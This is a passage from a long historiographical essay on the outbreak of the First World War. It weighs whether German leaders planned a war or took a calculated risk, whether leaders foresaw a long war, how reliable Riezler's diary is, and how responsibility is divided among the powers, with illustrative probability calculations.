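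Fischer had slightly better support for the idea that the chancellor was changing his mind, since the Kaiser remarked that Bethmann Hollweg had got used to the thought of war. But Bethmann Hollweg could have got used to it without recommending it. The diary is good evidence that Germany's most important soldier wanted a war soon, but it does little to show that the government had decided to start one in 1914.

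### The reasoning behind the blank cheque

The evidence from July 1914 comes closer to showing a decision. The Kaiser's promise of 5 July expressly covered a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia. According to Szögyény-Marich, the Kaiser said he had been prepared for Russian hostility for many years, but that Russia would think hard before taking up arms. He therefore accepted the possibility of war but thought he had reason to expect that it would not happen.

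Bethmann Hollweg saw advantages for Germany whether or not war came. If Russia stayed out or France urged it to keep the peace, he reasoned, Germany would still have a chance "to break the Entente apart over this". Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, published in 1914-1918-online, quotes the remark and describes the strategy as defeating Russia, on the battlefield or at the negotiating table, before Russian rearmament took effect. The remark suggests calculated risk more than planned war, because Bethmann Hollweg hoped to divide his opponents by diplomacy rather than just find an excuse to attack them.

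The remark comes from the diary of Kurt Riezler, the chancellor's close adviser. Röhl distrusted the diary because he thought it obvious that Riezler had rewritten it after Germany's defeat to make Bethmann Hollweg's policy look better. Coutinho calls this absurd and points out that Mombauer uses the same entries in her own collection of documents. If Röhl was right, the case for calculated risk loses an important piece of evidence. But Szögyény-Marich wrote his telegram on the day of the conversation, years before the defeat, and it contains the same combination of readiness for war and hope of avoiding it.

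On 18 July, Gottfried von Jagow, the head of the German foreign office, wrote to the ambassador in London that Russia was not ready to strike now but would be in a few years. In Fischer's paraphrase, Jagow called a struggle between "Teuton and Slav" inevitable and the present the best moment for it. Trachtenberg found no mention of such a struggle in the original letter. Jagow had written that hostility to Germany was growing among the Slavs in Russia. He concluded from Russia's weakness that it would want to avoid war for now, so the Austro-Serbian conflict could stay local, although the same weakness could also have been a reason to attack.

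Mulligan says that on 5 July German leaders considered a general war a risk but not a probability. They expected the tsar to feel solidarity with a fellow monarch and to refuse to protect a state that had allegedly sheltered assassins. Bethmann Hollweg also thought that if a general war did come, 1914 would be a better time for it than several years later. Mombauer thinks German leaders saw a much greater danger. In her statement for the BBC, she wrote that the governments in Berlin and Vienna both knew Russia was almost certain to come to Serbia's aid.

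Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg gave her view some support in February 1913, when he said it was "almost impossible" for Russia to stand by while Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia. Trachtenberg cautions that the chancellor was trying to hold Vienna back at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. Even if he exaggerated, he clearly knew the argument, and in July 1914 he acted despite it.

Clark and Krumeich interpret the promise in similar ways but disagree about whether it was reckless. As Winkler quotes him, Clark denies that Germany was taking an irresponsible risk and describes its policy as a way of finding out how great a threat Russia posed. Krumeich also thinks Germany was testing Russia, and holds it mainly responsible for the war because of that. Krumeich's view seems more convincing, because if Russia was willing to fight, Germany would find out by being at war with it.

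Winkler thinks the military pushed the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, into the gamble. Until the summer of 1914, Bethmann Hollweg had rejected preventive war, a war begun now because the enemy is expected to be stronger later. He feared that a world war would strengthen the Social Democrats and might bring down the monarchy. Many on the German right hoped and expected that a war would instead end demands for democracy. When the Social Democratic leader August Bebel warned parliament in November 1911 that a world war would be a catastrophe, the response, according to the official record, was "great amusement" and shouts that things are better after every war.

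The deputies who laughed at the warning did not make policy, however, and Krumeich believes that nobody has been able to prove that Bethmann Hollweg acted for domestic reasons. Winkler has better evidence in a remark the chancellor made a few months after he fell from office. When Conrad Haussmann, a liberal member of parliament, asked him about 1914, he replied: "Lord, yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war." He added that this was true only if war was bound to come two years later anyway, and if the army was right that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not in 1916.

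Bethmann Hollweg had a motive to blame the generals, and he was looking back on a war that had gone badly. But he had no obvious motive to admit that the war was preventive, since the German government had always called it defensive. His admission also matches what his government wrote in July 1914 about Russia's growing strength.

### The pressure on Vienna to hurry

At first, the German ambassador in Vienna, Heinrich von Tschirschky, tried to calm the Austrians and reported to Berlin that he was using every opportunity to warn them against hasty steps. The Kaiser was furious and wrote in the margin: "Who authorized him to act that way? That is very stupid." He added that the Serbs had to be dealt with, and soon. According to 1914-1918-online, the foreign office took these notes as permission for Vienna to do as it pleased. Tschirschky stopped urging caution, and from then on the Austrians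 heard only encouragement from Berlin.

These notes strongly suggest that Germany did more than stand by its ally. The Kaiser overruled his ambassador, who had advised restraint, three days before Austria-Hungary formally asked for support. Yet the wish for speed fits a calculated risk better than a planned war, because a quick strike gave Austria-Hungary its best chance of defeating Serbia before Russia could react.

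Defenders of the planned-war reading can also point out that a war that began in the Balkans would involve Austria-Hungary from the start. German leaders could not be sure that it would fight beside them in a war that began over, say, Morocco. 1914-1918-online gives this as a reason why Berlin welcomed a Balkan crisis. But leaders who hoped to avoid a general war would also have wanted a reliable ally in case they failed.

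### The handling of British mediation

Röhl believed that in late July Bethmann Hollweg mainly wanted to undermine diplomacy so that the war could begin on the best possible terms. The chancellor wanted to persuade Germans that they were under attack, and to keep Britain out. There is good evidence that he cared about appearances. On 1 August, Müller wrote in his diary that the government had succeeded very well "in making us appear as the attacked". The Bavarian military attaché in Berlin, General von Wenninger, saw beaming faces and handshakes in the war ministry when news of Russia's general mobilisation arrived.

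The chancellor gave Grey's proposals only half-hearted support and tried to restrain Vienna only when it became clear that Britain would fight. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online calls the attempt too late and too weak.

Trachtenberg explains the delay without assuming a wish for war. In a crisis, governments often compromise only because they fear war, so a government that wants good terms has a reason to let the danger grow before it makes concessions. On this view, Bethmann Hollweg held out too long in a negotiation he still hoped to win. Schuker and Copeland think he was determined to go ahead and delayed mainly to make Russia look guilty.

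Trachtenberg shows that when Bethmann Hollweg spoke to Prussian ministers on 30 July, he summarised the Russian foreign minister's defence of a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only, and then raised objections to it. Fischer quoted him as telling the ministers that Russia did not want war and that Austria-Hungary had forced it to mobilise. If this had been the chancellor's own view of Russia's general mobilisation, it would seem to settle that he took the risk knowingly, because he would have known that there was still time to negotiate and used the mobilisation as a pretext. But Berlin did not learn of the general mobilisation until the next morning.

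At that meeting, Bethmann Hollweg said that governments had lost control and that "the stone had started rolling". The Kaiser wrote on a dispatch that day that a net had suddenly fallen over Germany's head, and he accused Britain of exploiting German loyalty to Austria. Neither man sounds as though a plan was working. Röhl could reply that they had wanted a war with France and Russia and were upset only about Britain, which would explain why Bethmann Hollweg changed course when he did. The Kaiser's note fits that reply quite well, but the reply fits less well with Mulligan's account, in which both men tried to withdraw part of the blank cheque once general war, and not just British intervention, had become probable.

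The case that Germany's leaders took a calculated risk is therefore stronger than the case that they planned a war. Moltke wanted war, and some other officers were pleased when it came. The Kaiser and the chancellor wanted a victory over Serbia and a divided Entente, and knew that they might get a general war instead. Gary Sheffield, also writing for the BBC, says the best one can say of the German and Austrian leaders is that they took "criminal risks with world peace". That judgement does not depend on the most contested parts of Fischer's evidence.

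### How a preventive war can look reasonable

An invented example shows how leaders can persuade themselves to start a preventive war. Suppose a government values victory at 1, continued peace at 0.7 and defeat at 0. Its generals put the chance of winning at 60% if war comes now, but only 40% if it comes in a few years, when the enemy has finished rearming. Fighting now is worth 0.6, less than the 0.7 for continued peace, so the government has no reason to attack if it expects peace to last.

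Now suppose it believes there is a probability *q* that war will come later anyway. If it waits, it gets peace with probability 1 − *q*, and a later war, worth 0.4, with probability *q*. Waiting is worth

0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q* = 0.7 − 0.3*q*.

Fighting now looks better if 0.7 − 0.3*q* < 0.6, so *q* must be more than one-third. If *q* is 20%, waiting is worth 0.64 and the government keeps the peace, but if *q* is 50%, waiting is worth 0.55 and it attacks. When Moltke called war inevitable, he in effect set *q* at 100%, which makes waiting worth only 0.4.

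The forecast of decline matters just as much. If the chance of winning later were 50% instead of 40%, *q* would have to exceed one-half. If the chance of winning later were still 60%, there would be no reason to start a war now, even if a later one were certain.

German leaders in July 1914 were not choosing simply between war and peace, though. They were deciding whether to back Austria-Hungary, which could lead either to war or to a diplomatic triumph. Suppose the triumph is worth 0.8 and there is a probability *w* that Russia fights. Backing Austria-Hungary is then worth

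0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.2*w*.

A government that puts *q* at 20% would not start a war outright, but it will still back its ally as long as it thinks the chance of Russia fighting is below 80%, because 0.8 − 0.2*w* is then greater than 0.64. It would much prefer Russia to back down, but it is willing to run a very high risk of war because it fears the future enough to see war now as a tolerable second-best. This is close to the attitude Mulligan attributes to Bethmann Hollweg.

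The calculation is deliberate at every step, but it depends on the value of *q*, which Germany's leaders could only estimate. Schuker argues that they had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army, and that a vague, hypothetical threat cannot make a war preventive. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, finds German fears of a rearmed Russia more reasonable. The Kaiser told the Austrian ambassador that Russia would always be hostile, but the ambassador did not report him giving any evidence. If the Kaiser was wrong, Germany's leaders knowingly took an enormous risk to escape a danger they had overestimated.

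The result also depends on the value of victory. If the war would be so destructive that even winning was worth only 0.5, fighting now would be worth 0.3 and waiting 0.7 − 0.5*q*, so attacking would look better than waiting only if *q* exceeded 80%.

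## Whether the leaders of 1914 foresaw the disaster

Clark wrote that the leaders of 1914 were blind to the horror ahead, while many of his critics think they understood the danger and ran the risk anyway. For much of the twentieth century, most historians would have agreed with Clark, because they believed that the generals and ministers of 1914 had expected a war of a few months. Specialists have largely given up that belief since the 1990s.

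### The short-war illusion

Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) is the most popular version of the old belief that the leaders of 1914 didn't foresee the disaster. Laqueur's summary in the London Review of Books is that her statesmen stumbled into a catastrophe they couldn't begin to imagine, thinking their armies would be "home before the leaves fall". Academics call this belief the short-war illusion, after Lancelot Farrar's book *The short-war illusion* (1973). The argument was that Europe's armies believed in the power of the attack, so their commanders expected one or two great battles to decide the war, and ministers who relied on those commanders expected small losses.

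The war plans seem to support this. Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor as chief of the German general staff, was convinced he could beat France within a few weeks, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*. All the other continental armies planned to attack early.

In *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914*, Stig Förster (1995) challenged the short-war thesis, which the article's subtitle calls a myth. Other military historians, including Holger Herwig, came to similar conclusions. Morgan-Owen (2025) argues in *Imagined War* that German planners had worried about a long war for more than thirty years and thought it possible, perhaps likely. They also thought Germany would probably lose it, because its enemies had more people and more money. They planned for a quick campaign because they were afraid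 of a slow one, so their planning doesn't necessarily mean they expected a quick victory.

Moltke decided not to march through the Netherlands, although doing so would have given his armies more room. Morgan-Owen cites Mombauer's explanation that Moltke wanted to keep the country neutral as a "wind pipe" through which Germany could draw supplies from overseas. This precaution is hard to explain unless he thought the war could last longer than six weeks.

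The other powers had similar expectations. Joffre attacked in August 1914 to pin down German troops while Russia advanced in the east, and did not count on the attack to win the war. Britain began raising a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915, and hardly any politicians objected that the fighting would be over by then. Even the phrase "over by Christmas" spread mainly as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

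Keir Lieber draws the boldest conclusion from this research in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*. He argues that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, knowing that the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. However, the evidence that they expected a long war is much stronger than the evidence that they sought to dominate the continent, and a general could dread a long war without having planned any war.

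German officers and civilian leaders may also have had different expectations of the war. Förster suggests that officers were willing to risk war partly because their high social standing depended on their claim to be able to deliver victories. If so, they had a strong motive to hide their doubts from civilians, and the chancellor's advisers may have heard mostly the general staff's more confident views. According to *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012), a reprint of a 1969 article, the general staff promised Bethmann Hollweg a good chance of winning a war against France and Russia.

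### Warnings in writing

Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker, made the most detailed public forecast in a study of modern warfare published in several volumes at the end of the 1890s. He argued that the new rifles and guns would make crossing open ground almost suicidal. Armies would therefore dig in, neither side would be able to break through, and the war would go on until one society ran out of food or money. He expected "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations".

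Bloch meant this as an argument for peace, but a reader could draw a more dangerous conclusion from the same facts. Kurt Riezler, Bethmann Hollweg's adviser, argued in a 1914 book that the great powers would no longer fight each other for gain, because each threatened the others with destruction. He thought a clever government could use that fear to win limited advantages by bluffing. Afflerbach (2008) points out in *Ein Fukuyama seiner Zeit?* that contemporary reviewers found the book cheerful. On Riezler's theory, the worse a war would be, the safer it is to threaten one, since the other side will surely back down, but this fails if the other side has reached the same conclusion.

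Soldiers had been warning of a long war for decades. In 1890 the elder Helmuth von Moltke, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, told the German parliament that the next war might last seven years or thirty. His nephew, the younger Moltke, took over the general staff in 1906 and around that time told the Kaiser to expect "a long wearisome struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won.

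Moltke gave his most striking warning on 29 July 1914, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, in an appraisal he sent to the chancellor. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) predicted that Austria-Hungary would have to mobilise its whole army to protect itself from Russia, which would make a clash with Russia inevitable. Germany would then have to mobilise to help its ally, and France would join in because of its treaty with Russia. At that point "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe" could begin. He wrote that only a miracle could prevent a war that would "destroy, for decades to come, almost all of European civilization".

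Moltke does not sound as if he expected an easy victory, but he did not go on to propose that Germany restrain Austria-Hungary. He wanted to establish quickly whether Russia and France were willing to fight, because Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. In effect he was arguing for early mobilisation, and describing the war as frightening helped to make his case urgent. He may still have meant what he said. According to *Kriegsursachen und Kriegsausbruch 1914* (2020), all he knew by 1 August about the war he was starting in the west was that it would not end in a German victory by Christmas.

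Bethmann Hollweg had also considered the possible consequences of a war. On 4 June 1914, more than three weeks before the assassination, he told the Bavarian ambassador that he rejected a preventive strike because it "would topple several thrones". The ambassador reported the conversation the same day. The German, Austrian and Russian emperors had all lost their thrones by the end of 1918.

Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's best-known remarks from July are in Riezler's diary. On 8 July, two days after Bethmann Hollweg had confirmed the blank cheque, Riezler recorded him as saying that an attack on Serbia "can lead to world war", and that a general war would overturn everything that existed, however it ended. In the entry for 14 July, the chancellor called his policy "a leap in the dark and as such the most serious duty".

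Jarausch thinks Bethmann Hollweg distinguished between two kinds of general war. He preferred a local war and would accept a continental one against France and Russia, but he thought a world war, with Britain also on the other side, too dangerous. This distinction helps explain his gamble, because he knew a world war was possible but had persuaded himself that Germany could survive a continental one.

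In London, Grey told the Austrian ambassador on 23 July that a war among four great powers would bring "a complete collapse of European credit and industry". The next day Asquith wrote that Europe was close to "real Armageddon", but that there was happily no reason why Britain should be "anything more than spectators". On 3 August, the day before Britain entered the war, Grey told the House of Commons that if Britain fought it would "suffer but little more" than if it stood aside. He was thinking chiefly of trade, and did not foresee the deaths of more than 700,000 British servicemen.

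The tsar came closer to acting on his fear. On 29 July, after a telegram from the Kaiser, he refused to go through with general mobilisation. *The Sleepwalkers* quotes him as saying, "I will not become responsible for a monstrous slaughter". He gave way the following afternoon and allowed the mobilisation.

### Can Riezler's diary be trusted?

Much of what historians say about Bethmann Hollweg's thinking depends on Riezler's notes. The chancellor's own papers did not survive 1945, and Afflerbach calls the notes the only way to learn what he thought. Even if they are authentic, they are difficult to use as evidence, because Riezler mixed what he heard with what he thought about it, and it is often impossible to tell whose opinion he was recording.

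The dispute over authenticity began after Karl Dietrich Erdmann published Riezler's diary in 1972. Erdmann was a declared opponent of Fischer, and Riezler's heirs did not let other scholars see the originals, so Fischer's supporters suspected Erdmann of doctoring the text, although he had tried to get the papers opened. When Bernd Sösemann gained access, he compared the edition line by line with the notebooks and loose sheets in the German federal archive and found extensive deletions that Erdmann had not mentioned. He mainly criticized the quality of the editing. He thought Erdmann had smoothed over a difficult source rather than falsified its account of the war.

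The more serious problem is that Riezler later reworked the surviving entries for the July Crisis and the originals are lost, as Sösemann writes in 1914-1918-Online's *Riezler, Kurt* (2016). According to Brown's *Meine Liebe Käthe* (2015), Riezler's brother destroyed the pre-war volumes in the 1950s. Sösemann still considers the reworked entries valuable and published a critical edition of them in 2014. The historian Volker Ullrich had concluded in 1997 that most of the doubts about them were unfounded.

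Even if Ullrich is right in general, some of Riezler's sentences deserve more suspicion than others. Anyone rewriting his notes after a catastrophe would be tempted to show that his chief foresaw it, and "can lead to world war" is the kind of phrase he would be likely to add or sharpen. Röhl's suspicion that Riezler wanted to make the chancellor's policy look better applies more to the passages in which Bethmann Hollweg hopes that Russia will stay out. The originals are lost, so neither kind of passage can be checked against them. But the Bavarian ambassador's report from June, which is independent of Riezler, also describes the chancellor as expecting a war to bring down monarchies. The "leap in the dark" is therefore plausible as a record of his mood, though the exact words are not reliable enough to support much of an argument.

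Riezler's letters to his fiancée, Käthe Liebermann, avoid the problem of rewriting. The sociologist Günther Roth came across them in a Baltimore attic in 2009. They begin on 17 August 1914, when Riezler went with the chancellor to military headquarters. Five days later he told her that the war was "not wanted, but still calculated", and that it had broken out at the most opportune moment. Roth is struck by how certain everyone at headquarters was of victory in the first month. By 27 October Riezler was writing that "the dream of winning on all three sides is over".

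Riezler's letters are the best evidence here for military confidence in August 1914, and they are hard to reconcile with a simple picture of men who knew they were heading for disaster. But the German armies were advancing rapidly when he wrote the first ones, and good news can make people forget an earlier fear. The letters are not evidence of how confident the same people had been on 5 July, before any victories.

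### Hope of a short war, fear of a long one

In the conclusion of *The Sleepwalkers*, Clark writes that for many of the statesmen, hope of a short war and fear of a long one seem to have "canceled each other out", which kept them from appreciating the risks more fully. This supports much of Förster's argument, since people cannot fear a long war without having thought of it. Clark also says that none of the prizes they were competing for was worth the cataclysm, and asks whether they understood how high the stakes were.

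It is worth asking when a hope and a fear really would cancel out. Suppose a minister counts a short, victorious war as a gain of 1 and a long war as a loss of *L*, and thinks the chance of a long war is *p*. His hope and fear balance when

1 − *p* = *pL*, or *p* = 1/(1 + *L*).

If a leader thinks a long war would be as bad as a short one would be good (*L* = 1), the expected gain and loss balance at even odds. If he thinks it would be ten times as bad (*L* = 10), they balance only when he puts the chance of a long war at one in eleven, or about 9%. At even odds, he would then expect a net loss 4.5 times as large as the gain from a short war.

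A minister who thought a long war likely, and still felt that his hope for a short war balanced his fear of a long one, must either have imagined the long war as much less terrible than it was or never have weighed the two, moving instead from one feeling to the other. Clark's wording suggests the second, as does Asquith's letter, which goes from Armageddon to Britain as a spectator in two sentences. The calculation also leaves out the fear of a worse war later, which could make a German minister accept a gamble that otherwise looked bad.

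### How the three readings fare

If sleepwalking means being unaware of the danger, the leaders of 1914 were not sleepwalking. Moltke, Bethmann Hollweg, Grey, Asquith and the tsar all said before their countries went to war that something dreadful might happen. Riezler's diary and many other documents are evidence that they knew the danger, and Clark himself does not claim that they were unaware of it.

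The claim that the leaders knew of the danger but not its scale is much harder to settle. Their general descriptions were accurate. Thrones fell, credit collapsed, and the war killed ten to thirteen million soldiers, on Clark's figures, so it could fairly be called the mutual destruction of civilised states. But nobody quoted here estimated how many would die, or compared the likely losses with the likely gains and asked whether Serbia was worth a war.

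People can describe a danger without grasping it, as some smokers do with lung cancer. One reasonable test is whether the belief changes what a person does, and by that test the record is mixed. Moltke feared a long war enough to keep the Netherlands neutral in case one came. But a government that expected a siege would probably have set up an office to manage raw materials before the war, and Germany created one only in August 1914, after the war had started.

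But the test can't distinguish someone who fails to grasp a danger from someone who fully grasps it and runs the risk anyway because he cares more about something else, such as his country's prestige or his army's standing. This is why Förster and Clark can agree on most of the facts about the generals and disagree about whether to call them blind. Förster seems to have the stronger case on the military leaders. The civilians, however, depended on the generals for their picture of war, so they may quite plausibly have been blind to its scale.

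New documents could change that judgement. A memorandum from before July 1914 that estimated the deaths and cost of a war lasting several years, with Bethmann Hollweg's notes in the margin, would make it hard to maintain that he did not know how much he was risking. Private letters in which Moltke looked forward to a victorious peace by the autumn would instead strengthen the case that the short-war illusion was real.

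The sleepwalking metaphor holds up best as a claim that leaders failed to see what their choices would produce together, at least in the first weeks of the crisis. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's policy depended on several other governments behaving as he hoped. Austria-Hungary had to strike fast, but on 11 July Riezler was already complaining that the Austrians "seem to need an eternity to mobilize". Russia had to hold back, and Britain had to stay out at the start. As late as 23 July, Bethmann Hollweg assured the Kaiser that Britain probably would. On 9 July he had told his deputy, Clemens von Delbrück, about the planned ultimatum, and Delbrück had answered, "That means war." According to Delbrück's memoirs, Bethmann Hollweg still believed he could keep the war local.

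But the leaders understood how such disasters happen. Riezler had warned in his book that a government which bluffs too far may be unable to retreat, because of its own ambition and the anger of nationalists at home. Moltke's memorandum of 29 July describes how the powers' moves would provoke one another, and gets nearly every step right, but it leaves out Germany's part in this. He thought Russia had "cleverly orchestrated" the affair and presented each German move as forced. He did not consider that German mobilisation would look as threatening in St Petersburg as Russian preparations looked to him.

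By then it was also late. It matters more whether anyone in Berlin had traced the same sequence by 5 July, when Germany could still have stopped it by refusing to support Austria-Hungary. Mombauer believes that Berlin and Vienna knew Russia was almost certain to fight, so she would expect that someone had. Suppose a paper from the first week of July predicted Russian, French and British intervention, and the chancellor read it before he confirmed the blank cheque. That would weaken Clark's account more than warnings about how terrible the war would be.

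## How evenly responsibility for 1914 is shared

Germany's leaders knowingly risked a general war, but they could not have had one without opponents who were also prepared to fight. Historians comparing the governments of 1914 often argue past one another because they are answering different questions. In *Easy Going Procrastinators*, in the London Review of Books, Ferdinand Mount distinguishes the questions of how the war started, who could have prevented it, and who was to blame. Blame is easier to discuss when it is tied to a more definite question, such as which government knowingly took the largest risk. A government can contribute a great deal to a war without being able to prevent it, or without knowingly risking it.

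### France and Russia

Stefan Schmidt's 2009 study of French policy is the most important evidence that leaders outside Berlin and Vienna also accepted the risk of war. According to Mombauer's summary of the study, Poincaré wanted a political victory for France and its partners rather than a war, but was prepared to fight if Germany escalated the crisis. Bethmann Hollweg took a similar calculated risk.

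Marc Trachtenberg thinks the resemblance goes further. In the debate that Jervis and colleagues published, he points out that the French general staff concluded in September 1912 that a war over Serbia would put Germany and Austria-Hungary "at the mercy of the Entente". France could also be sure of Russian help in such a war, but not in a purely Franco-German quarrel. On 30 July 1914 General Édouard de Castelnau, the army's second-highest officer, wrote that there would never be a better occasion strategically. The same day, the Russian military attaché noticed "unconcealed joy" at the general staff in Paris, much like the beaming faces in the war ministry in Berlin a day later.

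Trachtenberg's most striking example is a diary entry from 6 August, in which President Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation, because a peace without victory would leave Germany as powerful as ever. Someone who preferred war now to war later would reason this way. But German troops had invaded Belgium two days earlier, so the entry is weak evidence of what Poincaré wanted in July.

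Sean McMeekin makes the strongest charge against Russia, writing in 2011 that the war was "Russia's war even more than it was Germany's". He argues that Russian leaders wanted Constantinople and the Straits, the passage from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean, and used the July Crisis to get them. He also calls Russia's partial mobilisation a fiction, because the army had no workable way to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. In his view, Russia announced it only to persuade France and Britain that it was not provoking Germany.

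Few specialists accept all of this. Thomas Otte finds no evidence that Russia had aggressive designs, and Keith Neilson called the interpretation "at best misleading and at worst wrong on many levels". Gerd Krumeich describes the measures of 24 and 25 July as "armed diplomacy" of a kind Russia had already used during the Balkan Wars, and says they left room for talks. Mombauer objects to McMeekin's method of studying only Russia, just as Fischer studied only Germany.

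McMeekin's defence of the Germans is also weaker than it first seems. In the Carnegie Council's *July 1914*, an interviewer suggested that German leaders "firmly believed" the war could be kept local, and McMeekin corrected this to "fervently hoped". Leaders who only hoped the war would stay local must have known it might spread.

The objections to McMeekin mostly concern Russia's motives and do not refute the simpler claim that Russia was willing to go to war. Trachtenberg, drawing on a 2015 book by Dominic Lieven, argues that until 1911 Russian ministers thought they had to avoid war in almost all circumstances, but that by July 1914 most would accept one rather than give way over Serbia. Few of them hoped for war. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings during the crisis but privately made sure Sazonov knew how weak the army was.

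Two contributors to the same debate reject the comparison with Germany. One of them, Stephen Schuker, argues that in France and Russia preventive-war thinking was largely confined to soldiers, who had little power there. His argument is more convincing for France than for Russia. Planners in both Paris and Berlin thought the way to win quickly was to advance through Belgium, but French ministers ordered their generals to drop the idea, while German ministers did not object to their own generals' plan. In Russia, most ministers seem to have sided with Sukhomlinov when he pressed for risky military measures in November 1912, at least according to Kokovtsov's memoirs.

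Dale Copeland argues that France and Russia would have preferred to keep things as they were, and mobilised only because they thought war was days away. He probably overstates how much Germany wanted a continental war, but he is right that the timing matters. The French general Castelnau was pleased about a war that seemed to be coming anyway, whereas the Kaiser promised Austria-Hungary his support on 5 July, before any great power had begun to mobilise.

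### Britain and the chance to stop the war

Jörn Leonhard, whose history of the war appeared in 2014, agrees with Clark that every government helped to escalate the crisis. But he thinks Germany and Britain held "the key for a de-escalation". Germany could have refused to back Austria-Hungary, and Britain could have made its position clear instead of letting German leaders hope it would stay neutral while French and Russian leaders hoped it would fight.

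Events in December 1912 suggest that Britain could deter Germany and that Germany could restrain Austria-Hungary. Haldane's warning to the German ambassador, quoted in *Beginning the Great War* (Cambridge University Press, 2014), expressly covered a European war that began with an Austrian invasion of Serbia. Grey added on 4 December that Russia would fight rather than accept another humiliation like the one over Bosnia. Another extract from Cambridge University Press credits the threat of British intervention with deterring Germany on 8 December, and the loss of German support with dissuading Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia on 11 December.

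But the same episode weakens Leonhard's complaint about Britain, because German leaders had already heard a plain answer. Grey also had a reason to be vague in July 1914. A firm promise to France and Russia might have deterred Germany, but it might also have encouraged Russia to take more risks. His divided cabinet would not have let him give one, whereas Germany only had to withhold or withdraw its own promise.

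Otte finds "recklessness" in every capital except London and considers Grey's efforts for peace sincere. Clark calls the British mediation proposals "half-hearted". Andreas Rose goes further, arguing that British officials largely invented the German threat and that fear of Russia was the main reason Britain would not stay neutral. Even if Rose is right about the officials' motives, he has not shown that Britain started or escalated the crisis.

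In January 2014 Dominik Geppert and two other German academics accused Britain more directly, writing that it had the weakest right to fight because it had no immediate interest in a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and that only its entry made the conflict a global disaster. Mombauer replies that Britain intervened in a war in which Germany was attacking Belgium and France, not in one between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. British entry made the war larger, but Germany, France and Russia were already fighting a general war.

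### Why many guilty parties need not be equally guilty

Several historians who wrote after Clark still hold some powers more responsible than others. Volker Berghahn says there is no need for "a roundtrip through the capitals of Europe" to find people more responsible than the two emperors in Berlin and Vienna and their advisers. Max Hastings thinks Germany bears the principal blame, even if it did not conspire to bring about war, because it could have restrained Austria-Hungary and chose not to. Margaret MacMillan places the most responsibility on Austria-Hungary for its determination to destroy Serbia, Germany for backing Austria-Hungary, and Russia for its impatience to mobilise. She thinks France and Britain did not want war but might have done more to prevent it.

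MacMillan's ranking is the most useful of these because she ties each of the three powers to a particular decision, which critics can examine. Berghahn may well be right about Berlin and Vienna, but nobody can know that without also studying the decisions made in the other capitals, which he considers unnecessary.

It matters what a ranking of responsibility measures, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a general war is 5% at the start of July, 35% after Germany has promised its support and Austria-Hungary has attacked Serbia, and 90% after Russia has ordered general mobilisation. The German and Austrian decisions together add 30 percentage points and the Russian one adds 55, so on these figures Russia contributed most.

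But suppose that Russian leaders believed before mobilising that Germany would attack anyway, and put the chance of war at 80%. By their own estimate, they raised it by only 10 points. If the leaders in Berlin and Vienna estimated the effects of their decisions correctly, they knowingly raised it by three times as much, when peace was otherwise very likely. This reverses how the two sides rank in responsibility, even though their actions are the same.

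Sazonov told the tsar on 30 July that the Germans were determined to go to war. Russia's leaders bear more of the responsibility if he said this mainly to win the argument than if he believed it, in which case they thought they were responding to an existing danger. Either way, they acted in a crisis that Austria-Hungary and Germany had deliberately begun. The evidence therefore favours a ranking close to MacMillan's, with the governments in Vienna and Berlin knowingly taking the largest risk and the Russian government coming next.

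Trachtenberg warns against turning a ranking like this directly into a moral verdict. By one estimate, President Kennedy accepted a one-in-three chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and most people admire how he handled it. Trachtenberg also objects to the argument that Germany should have backed down because it should have known Russia was committed to Serbia. If commitment excuses a government, he says, a driver can escape blame for a crash by throwing his steering wheel out the window.

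These are good reasons to ask what a gamble was for and whether there was a safer alternative. Trachtenberg thinks Austria-Hungary's survival as a great power was at stake, which would count in its favour. But anyone who defends Germany this way has to show that the danger justified such a large gamble, not just that other governments gambled too.

### The ranking in Clark's book

Clark declines to rank the powers by responsibility, but Mombauer thinks he does so implicitly. She says his harsh view of Serbia "sits somewhat uneasily" with his wish to end the blame game. He also presents France and Russia as schemers willing to risk war, which makes Germany's conduct look more defensive.

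Clark has used the same kind of argument. Reviewing MacMillan's book in the London Review of Books, he wrote that she refused to give a verdict but built the book around "an implicitly Fischerian narrative", in which Germany provokes and the others respond. He noted that the Kaiser gets more space than all the other sovereigns and leaders combined, as does Germany's war plan compared with those of the other powers. He overlooked the passage in which MacMillan openly ranks the powers, but it is fair to judge a historian by emphasis as well as by declared conclusions.

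On the same test, Clark's book also leans in one direction. Anderson writes in *Pathbreakers High and Low* that Serbia and Austria-Hungary get about sixty pages each, and that Clark doesn't examine the internal politics of any other power in comparable detail. Anderson suggests that this is partly because earlier historians had covered the others better. Clark uses those pages mostly to defend Austria-Hungary and to accuse Serbia, which is stronger evidence of a lean than the page count.

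Some of the accusation is well founded. More than a month before the assassination, Pašić noted reports of the border crossings and connected them with a known member of the Black Hand. This is good evidence that Serbian officials contributed to the crisis, and it suggests that he had some chance of preventing the assassination. But it does not show that he gambled on a general war, as ministers in Vienna did when they chose to attack Serbia.

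Readers disagree about how Clark judges the powers. Anderson praises the book for "the equity of its judgments". *The burden of guilt and German politics in Europe*, an August 2014 blog post from Oxford University Press, attributes to Clark the conclusion that the leaders of the five great powers and Serbia bear "somewhat equal responsibility". But a historian who considers "blame" an unhelpful category cannot also say that everyone deserves an equal share of it, because that still assigns blame.

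### How Germans and Serbs received the book

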